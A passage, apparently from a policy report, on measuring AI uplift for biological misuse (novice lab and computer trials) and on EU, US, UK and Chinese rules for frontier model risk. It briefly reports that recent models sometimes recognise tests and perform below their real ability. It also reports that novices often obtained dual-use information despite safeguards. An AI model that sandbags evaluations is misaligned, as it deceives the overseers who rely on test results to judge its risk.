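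Some newer tests measure research judgement. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects in drug discovery and genomics and had them decide what to do next. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but seldom chose the right next one. When given a one-sentence hint, they often showed that they had the relevant knowledge, so the score depends partly on how much the tester helps.

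### Novices at a computer

Evaluators can measure uplift directly only by giving the model to people. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet. The novices worked on eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity and had up to 13 hours for the longest.

The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the eight sets had scores from experts using only the internet, and the AI-assisted novices beat the experts on three of them. The models alone often did better than the AI-assisted novices. Of the participants, 89.6% said they had little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards.

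This is strong evidence of uplift on biology tasks that people do on a computer. It can't show whether the same novices could have done the physical lab work.

### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory biology. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked without human guidance on five tasks that together were a harmless stand-in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off.

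The main result was a difference of one person. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%).

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and experts and skilled forecasters in a companion survey predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

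The AI group had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks. Its clearest advantage was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. That difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have done anything from reducing success by about a quarter to more than doubling it. They estimated an 85.5% probability that AI had at least some benefit.

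Small gains could matter more than they seem to if they compound. A factor of 1.42 at each of three successive tasks would multiply the chance of completing all three by nearly 2.9. Hong and colleagues' pooled model gives a factor of only 1.32 for the core tasks, also with a wide interval. The trial therefore shows no sign of compounding but can't rule it out.

The wide interval also shows how a biological trigger like the one Anterola and colleagues sketch might work in practice. Their rule would be based on the top tenth of plausible values. If the uncertainty around the estimate of 1.42 follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the top tenth starts at roughly 2.1, just above their example trigger of 2. The trial covers too little of the process for the rule to apply, but a similarly imprecise result for the whole process would set off the trigger, even though many experts found this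 result reassuring. That may be an advantage of the rule, since a company that wanted to stay below the trigger would have good reason to pay for a larger trial.

### Was it the hands or the advice?

Some of the trial's results fit the view that laboratory work requires skills that text can't teach. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and in the cell-growing task, heavier users of AI did no better than lighter ones.

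Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reached a less comforting conclusion after reviewing the participants' AI conversations and laboratory notebooks with others from SecureBio and RAND. In one task, which began with planning at a computer, 12 people in the AI group succeeded. The original records suggested that 56 had started the practical work with a sound plan, which would put the success rate at only 21%. The notebooks showed that only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 41% of those people succeeded.

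Wrong advice from the models probably explains many of the failures that looked like clumsiness. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes and cope better with poorly worded questions, so the trial is weak evidence about current models. People's practical skill is likely to change slowly, but the models' advice can improve with every release.

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. They supplied the laboratory and the materials, so the trial didn't test how hard it is to obtain either. Participants also never had to combine the tasks into one project.

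### A joint study that can't compare developers

This trial is also the closest developers have come to a joint laboratory study. The Frontier Model Forum helped pay for it and had a representative on its advisory board. The funders could comment on the design but had no authority over it, and the investigators didn't know who was in which group when they assessed the results.

The trial can't show whose model helped most. Participants in the AI group could switch freely between the three companies' models and use several at once, and two new models became available partway through. Letting participants mix models is a realistic way to test how AI in general affects a novice's performance, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular company's model has crossed a threshold.

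Britain has since set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million promised by OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times. Google DeepMind will also work with the Lab. The Lab could in principle run a trial that separates the models, but it has not yet produced such results.

### Why two uplift figures rarely compare

Four of the main studies with human participants produced these results:

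| Study | Task | Safeguards | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Draft a plan for acquiring a weapon | Removed | 25% | 63% |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Two quizzes on biological threats | On | 44.7% and 37.8% | 50.5% and 36.9% |
| Zhang | Eight sets of computer-based tasks | On | Reference group | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Hong and colleagues | Three core laboratory tasks | Classifiers off | 6.6% | 5.2% |

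Anthropic removed its model's safeguards for testing and OpenAI did not, so the first two rows don't show that Anthropic's model was more dangerous. A capability threshold requires a test without safeguards, while a release decision requires tests both with and without them.

Ratios of success rates with and without AI are also hard to compare across trials. If AI raises a success rate from 5% to 20%, the ratio is 4. If it raises the rate from 40% to 55%, the ratio is under 1.4, though the gain is 15 percentage points both times. A company that tests an easy task will therefore tend to report a smaller ratio than one that tests a hard task. The tools available without AI also differ between comparisons. Participants without AI in Hong and colleagues' trial had the internet of 2025, whereas OpenAI's lower threshold refers to the tools of 2021.

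Many of the tests are also private or belong to one company. Of the seven biological indicators that Anterola and colleagues reviewed, four had been used by a single developer. They consider Anthropic's trials with expert participants the most relevant to real risk, but outsiders can't replicate them. Claude Opus 4 had an uplift of 1.82 in those trials, but about 2.5 in the planning trial in the table. Opus 4.5 later scored 1.97, just below Anthropic's signal of 2, and Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. These differences could easily be noise, because the groups were small and no intervals were published.

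A test result can depend as much on how hard the tester tries to bring out a model's ability as on which model is tested. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work, though the models could have examined one. Specialists who knew how to question the models would presumably have got more from them. Even skilled testers may underestimate a model's ability, however. Anterola and colleagues point out that recent models sometimes recognize a test and may then perform below their real ability.

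Two companies that use different grading software might also give the same answer different scores. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities of Large Language Models*, tried using software to grade written answers on dual-use biology and concluded that its accuracy needed more rigorous study. New tests also keep appearing, such as the 100 laboratory tasks in OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026). Each new test adds information, but only one company will report results on it unless other developers adopt it.

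### What a shared trial would take

Finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money. The laboratory trial took four people more than a year. One of the people who ran it, writing for METR (2026), put its cost at $1.9 million, compared with $2.9 million for one well-known set of biology questions. Most of the trial's cost is fixed, so adding another model is fairly cheap.

Trial size is a bigger problem than the cost figure suggests. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, a trial needs roughly 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, by a standard approximation. Hong and colleagues had about 76 per group. Comparing two companies' models would take far more people, because the success rates with each probably differ by much less than a factor of two. Using easier tasks or scoring partial progress would reduce the numbers needed, but the results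 would be less closely tied to the outcome that matters.

Biological uplift results might be easier to compare if every developer reported uplift over the same reference model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people one of two models for the same eight-hour programming task. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot didn't test biology, and a single task is weak evidence about a whole field. But a biological version could use the same design, ideally with an open-weight reference model, because a company can withdraw a hosted model or change it without notice.

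The remaining difficulty is timing. Companies usually release a model days or a few weeks after finishing it, and four new frontier models came out during the laboratory trial. The METR post therefore proposes a trial about every six months, with quicker tests for each release in between. If a trial shows more uplift than expected, the developer can tighten the safeguards on its hosted models. The result would come too late for a model whose weights are already public, so the developer would need the evidence before release.

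## What does the EU code of practice require for biological risks?

The EU code of practice requires a developer to assess whether its model could help someone carry out a biological attack, set its own measurable limit on that risk, and keep the model off the market until the risk is within the limit. Companies that follow the code therefore decide whether to release a model in much the same way, but they can still disagree about how much help to an attacker is acceptable.

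### The law and the code

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, places extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable of these models. According to the law firm Steptoe, the Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate models. The computing threshold only helps determine which companies must look for dangers. Most biological design tools probably fall outside the category, because the Commission's test for a general-purpose model includes whether it can generate language, images or video.

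The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* explains that developers of these models must notify the Commission and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. For models on the market before the duties began, such as Claude Opus 4, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

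The code is one way to meet these duties. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, describes it as a voluntary tool with three chapters, of which only Safety and Security concerns systemic risk. Independent experts wrote that chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*). They note that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

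### One model, step by step

Suppose Aster, the hypothetical developer from earlier, has signed the code and is preparing a model that raises the success rate in an uplift trial from 20 to 32 people in 100.

Commitment 1 of the chapter requires Aster to write a frontier safety framework. The framework must describe the risk levels Aster will use, the safeguards for each level, and when Aster expects to reach the next level. Aster must complete the framework at least two weeks before release and give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

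Aster then identifies the risks under Commitment 2. Four are mandatory for every signatory: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The CBRN entry covers accidents as well as attacks. It includes significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors and significantly increasing the harm they could do, which roughly match the concerns behind the lower and upper biological thresholds, respectively. Aster must also write scenarios showing how its model could contribute to such harm.

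Commitment 3 and an appendix cover testing. Aster's testers need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and must be at least as good at drawing out its abilities as the attackers in Aster's scenarios. Samwald and colleagues suggest allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Qualified outsiders must also test the model, unless Aster searches early and can't find any, or the model qualifies for an exemption. An uplift study is only one of the methods listed, so Aster could have used question sets and red-team exercises instead. Aster must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but a label such as "moderate" is enough.

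Under Commitment 4, Aster compares the results with its own criteria. For CBRN risks, the criteria must include measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, with at least one tier that the model has not reached. Suppose Aster's first tier starts at an uplift of 10 percentage points and its second at 25. The model's uplift of 12 points puts it in the first tier. Aster must also leave a safety margin, because testers can miss abilities and safeguards can fail. With a margin of 5 points, it would treat a model with a measured uplift of 20 points as having reached the second tier. Aster may release the model only if it judges the risk acceptable.

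Aster's framework calls for classifiers and identity checks at the first tier. Commitment 5 lists these as example safeguards, along with filtering training data and refusal training, but doesn't make any of them compulsory. The safeguards Aster chooses must be robust enough against people who try to defeat them, given how it plans to release the model. This is much harder to achieve if the weights are downloadable, because attackers can then retrain the model. Under Commitment 6, Aster must also protect the weights from theft, including by a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. After adding safeguards, Aster assesses the risk again from the beginning.

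Commitment 7 requires Aster to give the AI Office, by the day of release, a report that explains why the risk is acceptable and what would change that judgement. The report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples could help the AI Office tell whether two companies' tests were equally hard, which is difficult to do from public reports. Aster can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim version and the AI Office considers Aster to be acting in good faith. The code does not require Aster to wait for approval before releasing the model.

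After release, Aster must monitor how people use the model. If the model is among the company's most capable, Aster must also normally update its report on the model every six months. If Aster changes the model in a way that undermines the original justification, it must redo the assessment before releasing the new version. Commitment 9 gives Aster 10 days to report a serious incident if the model contributed to a death, and 15 days if it contributed to serious harm to someone's health. A near miss doesn't require its own incident report, but may require Aster to update its report on the model.

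### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

| Question | Fixed for every signatory | Left to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks count? | CBRN and three others | Any further risks, and the scenarios |
| How should it test? | State-of-the-art methods, usually with outside evaluators | Which tests, and what to compare the model with |
| How much risk is too much? | Measurable tiers, a safety margin and a written justification | Where the tiers start, the size of the margin and the acceptable risk |
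| Which safeguards? | Ones robust enough for the planned release | The choice and combination |
| Who sees the results? | The AI Office | How much detail to publish in a summary |

Suppose Birch, which also signed the code, has an equally capable model but starts its first tier only when the success rate doubles. Its model has not reached any tier, so Birch could release it with much lighter safeguards than Aster's. Both companies' tiers are measurable. Signatories must interpret the code in light of its aim of reducing systemic risk, so the AI Office could challenge Birch's reasons, but the code contains no number it could hold Birch to.

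In 2025, there was a reasonable case for letting developers set their own limits on biological risk. Anterola and colleagues still thought in 2026 that there was too little evidence to support a numerical limit, and a bad one could have been hard to remove. But this approach lets companies with a product to sell decide how much danger the public should accept.

Google DeepMind's "severe scale" and Anthropic's "functionally substitute" are not measurable by themselves. Because the code requires measurable tiers, the AI Office could insist that the companies specify which results would count. Outsiders might not learn what they specify, because a company has to publish only a summary of its framework, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

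CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the chapter as a minimum standard of practice that may influence expectations worldwide. For biology, that description fits testing and reporting, where the code comes close to setting a common minimum. The code now has a regulator's backing, but it sets no common capability threshold.

### Do the exemptions lower standards?

A developer can skip some of the work for a new model, such as using outside evaluators and publishing a summary, if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant quick tests, apart from negligible differences, and it can't have weaker safeguards if this would materially increase the risk. The developer must also not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm.

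This provision is narrower than the marginal-risk clauses in some companies' frameworks. A developer needs detailed knowledge of the reference model, including its architecture and safeguards, so Aster could not normally use a rival's poorly guarded hosted service as its reference. The reference model must also have gone through the full assessment, with a report to the AI Office, unless it was on the market before the code was published on 10 July 2025.

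The exception for older models is a weak point. Claude Opus 4 qualifies by date, even though Anthropic could not rule out that it had passed the lower biological threshold. Anthropic could use it as a reference for a new model with comparable protection, unless there were reasonable grounds to think Claude Opus 4's risks unacceptable. Risk could also gradually increase, because the code lets developers disregard minor capability gains that don't materially increase the risk, and several such gains could add up if each model became the reference for the next. It is unclear from the text whether a model that used the exemption could itself become a reference. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped, which is a long time when a new model can appear every few months.

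A separate exemption works like a marginal-risk clause. A developer doesn't have to meet the code's security commitment for a model that is less capable than one anyone can download. This makes sense because someone who stole the model would gain little, and the developer must still have safeguards against misuse. But the exemption refers to capabilities in general. A model could be worse than an open-weight model at most tasks but better at biology, and the code doesn't specify which comparison counts.

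The rules on the "state of the art" have the opposite effect. Samwald and colleagues define best practice as what developers of these models accept as best, and the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology that goes beyond best practice. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art evaluations and risk modelling. If one laboratory finds a much better way to measure biological uplift, the others should eventually have to match it. This requirement is stronger than the Frontier Model Forum's idea of tying the minimum to the field's current baseline.

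The code requires only that safeguards be "appropriate", which can mean best practice, and its definition of the state of the art doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. The code is therefore more likely to improve the measurement of biological risk than to make companies accept less of it. Someone still has to decide when a new measurement method has become the state of the art. The signatories' taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, is meant to help them apply the code consistently and could consider such questions.

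### Who signed, and what must the others do?

The European Commission listed 21 companies as full signatories of the code in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign any of the code and is the only Frontier Model Forum member that has not signed. DeepSeek was not on the list, and TechInformed reported that the first list had no Chinese companies.

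A company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says such a company must demonstrate compliance by other means. It does not get the legal certainty that signatories do, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Orrick explains that the Commission focuses on whether signatories are following the code. A non-signatory has more freedom to design its own approach but must persuade the Commission that it is good enough.

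Releasing a model's weights doesn't remove the duties either. The Act exempts some open-source models from documentation rules, but according to the European Commission's *Article 53*, this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The Act therefore also covers the downloadable models that matter most for substitution.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information, and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. *Article 92* of the EU AI Act lets it request access to the model, including its source code, for these evaluations. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer to add safeguards. *Article 93* also lets it ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These powers are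 much less effective once people have copied a model's weights.

The European Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, withholds information, refuses access or ignores a requested measure. The Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion, and €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission must hear the company first and take its commitments under the code into account. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

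The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that August, on 24 August according to the lawyer Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered safety and security, including independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data.

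On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in response to specific incidents. The OpenAI incidents concerned cybersecurity, but the same power covers biological risk.

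Employees and contractors at AI companies can also alert the AI Office anonymously through a secure inbox, and companies that build on another developer's model have a separate channel (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026). The ordinary complaints tool does not cover the duties of general-purpose model developers, so members of the public could not use it to report weak biological safeguards.

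### Objections from industry and safety advocates

Meta argued that the code restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", as Euronews (2025) reported. The objection is weaker for biology than for the code as a whole, because this chapter lets a company choose its own tiers and safeguards. The chapter still burdens companies with testing, documentation and outside evaluation, and a vague standard such as "appropriate" leaves them unsure how much is enough. xAI also called parts of the Act and the code harmful to innovation, but it signed this chapter and said it supported AI safety.

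Safety advocates worry more about weak enforcement. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that SaferAI and other organizations urged the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet, SaferAI's policy lead, said the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted regulators to focus on the few companies with the most capable models before a major incident happened. A Commission official said the AI Office intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with developers.

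Dialogue has some advantages while nobody can reliably estimate harm from a biological test result, because a large fine over a disputed uplift study would be hard to defend in court. But the Commission can act without settling that dispute if a developer skipped outside testing, defined risk tiers that cannot be measured, or sent an incomplete report. Enforcing those duties first would give the AI Office comparable evidence from several companies, which it would need before challenging any developer's choice of acceptable risk.

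## How do the rules of the United States, Britain, China and others differ?

Outside the EU, governments differ mainly in how much choice they leave the developer. The US federal government and Britain test models for biological dangers only if the developer agrees. California makes the largest developers publish a plan for catastrophic risks and keep to it, and New York will do much the same from January 2027. China vets public chatbots before launch, but its binding rules deal mostly with other kinds of harm. None of these governments has set a numerical limit on how much help a model may give with a weapon.

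### The US government asks for access

No U.S. federal statute requires developers to test their models for biological dangers. It is a crime to develop a biological weapon or to knowingly help an organization develop one, but a company does not commit either crime merely by skipping its tests.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for American industry, has drafted guidance called *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. It advises developers to work out how people might misuse a model, measure the risk, and delay release until they can manage it. NIST issued a second draft in January 2025, and the Center for Health Security, a biosecurity group at Johns Hopkins University, commented on it that March. Even the final version would be voluntary.

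The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models before release under voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had joined by June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. In August 2025, the Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* advised CAISI to start with the outcomes it most wants to prevent, identify the model abilities that could lead to them, and only then design tests. Developers already run many costly biology tests, and a smaller set aimed at the worst outcomes would cost less and be easier for several companies to share.

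The newest US federal measure, Executive Order 14409, barely addresses biology. In the order, signed on 2 June 2026, President Trump asked developers to give the government early access to "covered frontier models". The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), bases that category on a classified test of cyber capabilities and does not mention biological weapons. A model that was exceptionally good at virology but poor at hacking could therefore fall outside it. The leading general models tend to be strong in both fields, so the omission probably matters more for specialized biology models.

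The access period lasts up to 30 days, with no minimum. It comes before the developer gives the model to other "trusted partners", who may have it well before the public does. The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence or approval process, and a developer that declines to take part breaks no rule.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and defends government networks, decides which models are covered. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The paper suggests that federally funded research centres check the assessments, since they don't depend on AI developers for money. The same kind of outside check could work for biology, where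 test details are often too sensitive to publish.

CBS News reported in September 2026 that companies don't have to reveal whether they took part in testing under the government's unpublished framework. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive". Outsiders can't tell from this whether the reviewers looked at biology.

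### California and New York enforce a company's own plan

California and New York have gone further than the federal government. In 2025, both states passed laws that require developers of large advanced models to write protocols against catastrophes such as a biological weapons attack, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, an Associated Press report published by Fox 32 Chicago.

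California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish and follow a frontier safety framework, and must release each new frontier model with a report that summarizes their assessment of catastrophic risk. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risks from using their models internally. This matters because a company may use a model for months before anyone outside knows about it.

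The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must come about in one of a few ways, such as the model giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon. The definition sets the size of the disaster, but it doesn't specify how probable a risk must be to count as "material" or how much uplift counts as expert-level assistance.

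California's law settles part of the argument about baselines. It excludes information that people can already find in substantially similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore can't dismiss hazardous information as harmless because a rival's chatbot already provides it. Some marginal-risk clauses allow that reasoning, which lets risk rise gradually. However, the exclusion concerns information, and it is less clear how it applies to an AI agent that carries out tasks for the user.

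The law's main limit is that it holds each company to its own promises, so the same conduct can be illegal for one developer and legal for another. Suppose two hypothetical developers, Aster and Birch, launch equally capable models in California without classifiers. Aster promised in its framework to use classifiers if its model raised the success rate by 10 percentage points, which it has, so the state's attorney general can sue it. Birch promised them only if the success rate doubled, which it has not, so Birch has complied.

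A cautious company lawyer would notice this and recommend vaguer promises. Aster could also weaken its framework before the launch if it published the new version and a justification within 30 days. This publication requirement is still better than letting companies change their policies quietly. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't stop both companies from settling on Birch's standard.

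The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek it. A fine of that size is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that barely meets the revenue test, and it is trivial for the largest developers. They would probably worry more about a public lawsuit over a broken safety promise than about the fine.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its first version would have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After negotiations with the governor, the legislature moved the law much closer to California's, with the same harm thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. New York requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California normally allows 15 days. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, and penalties can reach $1 million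 for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois legislators passed a similar bill in 2026 that adds an independent audit of whether a company follows its own policies.

### Does federal law override the states?

Congress had not overridden these state laws by the end of November 2026. The main attempts to override them over the previous year were an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, "none of them a statute", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

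The December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed to treat a state AI law as invalid wherever it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the commission lacks this authority. No court has settled the question. Colorado replaced its own, broader AI law in May, before any judge had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, so federal pressure may work without a court victory. California's law remains in force.

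Congress has come closer to overriding state laws. In June, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan circulated a House draft that would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft defined catastrophic risk using the same figures as California, 50 people and $1 billion. CAISI would have overseen large developers, with $300 million in funding over three years. Companies could have paid up to $1 million per violation per day, so a continuing violation could have cost far more than in California.

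The sponsors split the draft into several bills. Trahan's office said the one on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act, would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The version introduced in July barred states from adding "new substantive obligations" for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

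On 19 November, Trahan proposed letting more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The bill would then be a national minimum rather than a single national rulebook. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the change and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Her position is stronger because Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November.

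Technology companies object that different state laws fragment the market. For biological risk, the fragmentation is modest so far, because California and New York require similar documents about similar dangers. Under a federal floor, someone would also have to decide which state laws are "more protective". If a state required faster incident reports than federal law but imposed smaller fines, it isn't obvious which law would be more protective.

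Senators have been negotiating a tougher bill of their own. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that it would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws. The power to block releases would change biological safeguards far more than any current American law does, depending on how the bill defined "unsafe".

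### Britain tests but does not regulate

Britain's AI Security Institute has a clear mandate on biology. When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it listed chemical and biological weapons development among the risks the institute would study (Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic*). The institute has an annual budget of about £66 million, compared with $10 million for its American counterpart (a column in Mint's *AI oversight*). In October 2026, the government announced another £120 million for it (Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*).

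The institute can find serious problems, as it did with early versions of ChatGPT agent's safeguards, but it can't delay a launch or fine anyone. Developers decide whether to give it access and whether to act on its findings.

British testing of American models also appears to need at least tacit American consent. In October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had previously blocked testers outside the United States from seeing such models. The British announcement, as carried by WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), was more diplomatic, attributing the new evaluations to work with developers and the US government.

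Britain has no law on frontier AI, and the government's programme for the parliamentary session that began in May 2026 contained no AI bill, according to Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026* (2026). But a narrower law on biology is possible. In July, Keir Starmer's government promised in its *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) implementation report to examine options for legislation, including on "dual-use risks from AI-enabled biological capabilities", as soon as parliamentary time allows. Andy Burnham has since replaced Starmer as prime minister. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* found no progress on a general AI bill under Burnham by September.

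Narayan told developers in October not to release systems whose risks they cannot adequately control. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organization, responded in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that his plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". Ministers are also considering incident reporting, but it might apply only to operators of essential services, such as a hospital that is attacked, and not to the company whose model the attacker used.

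The new AI Biosecurity Lab doesn't fill this gap because the government has given it no powers over developers. It will be an independent non-profit whose first tasks are to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments, according to a government text in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. Hindustan Times reports that the Lab also aims to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon.

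OpenAI and Anthropic support the Lab largely with computing power, model credits and access to advanced models. This suits the Lab's defensive work and probably gives its scientists tools they couldn't otherwise afford. But the arrangement would be awkward if the government later asked the Lab to judge whether those companies' safeguards were good enough. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, describes Britain as trying to be an "honest broker" in AI oversight, a role that depends on being seen as independent.

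### China controls services more than biological ability

China requires more checks before a company can offer a chatbot to the public than Britain or the United States does. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require services that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials can warn a company, order corrections or suspend the service.

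The Measures ban content that promotes terrorism or endangers national security, which could cover instructions for a weapon. They set no capability threshold for biology, and they don't apply to models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public.

China's official guidance mentions biological weapons more explicitly. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which China's national cybersecurity standards committee published in September 2024 and revised a year later, warns that people could use AI to gain the knowledge needed for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The framework describes risks and recommends responses but sets no penalties of its own. In February 2024, the same committee issued security requirements for generative AI that told companies to watch for the use of AI in making biological or chemical weapons.

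Those requirements set target refusal rates, which the EU code and California's law don't. A model should refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set that it ought to answer. The second target is sensible because the first alone would reward models for refusing everything. But most of the risks that the questions must cover are ones like banned political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy, so a score of 95% is weak evidence of a model's safeguards against biological misuse. Companies also compile the question sets themselves, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

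The Measures cover services offered to people in mainland China. They don't cover someone abroad who downloads a Chinese open-weight model and runs it privately. Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework addresses model capabilities more directly and includes warning lines for biological risk, but it is not law.

### Other countries and joint work

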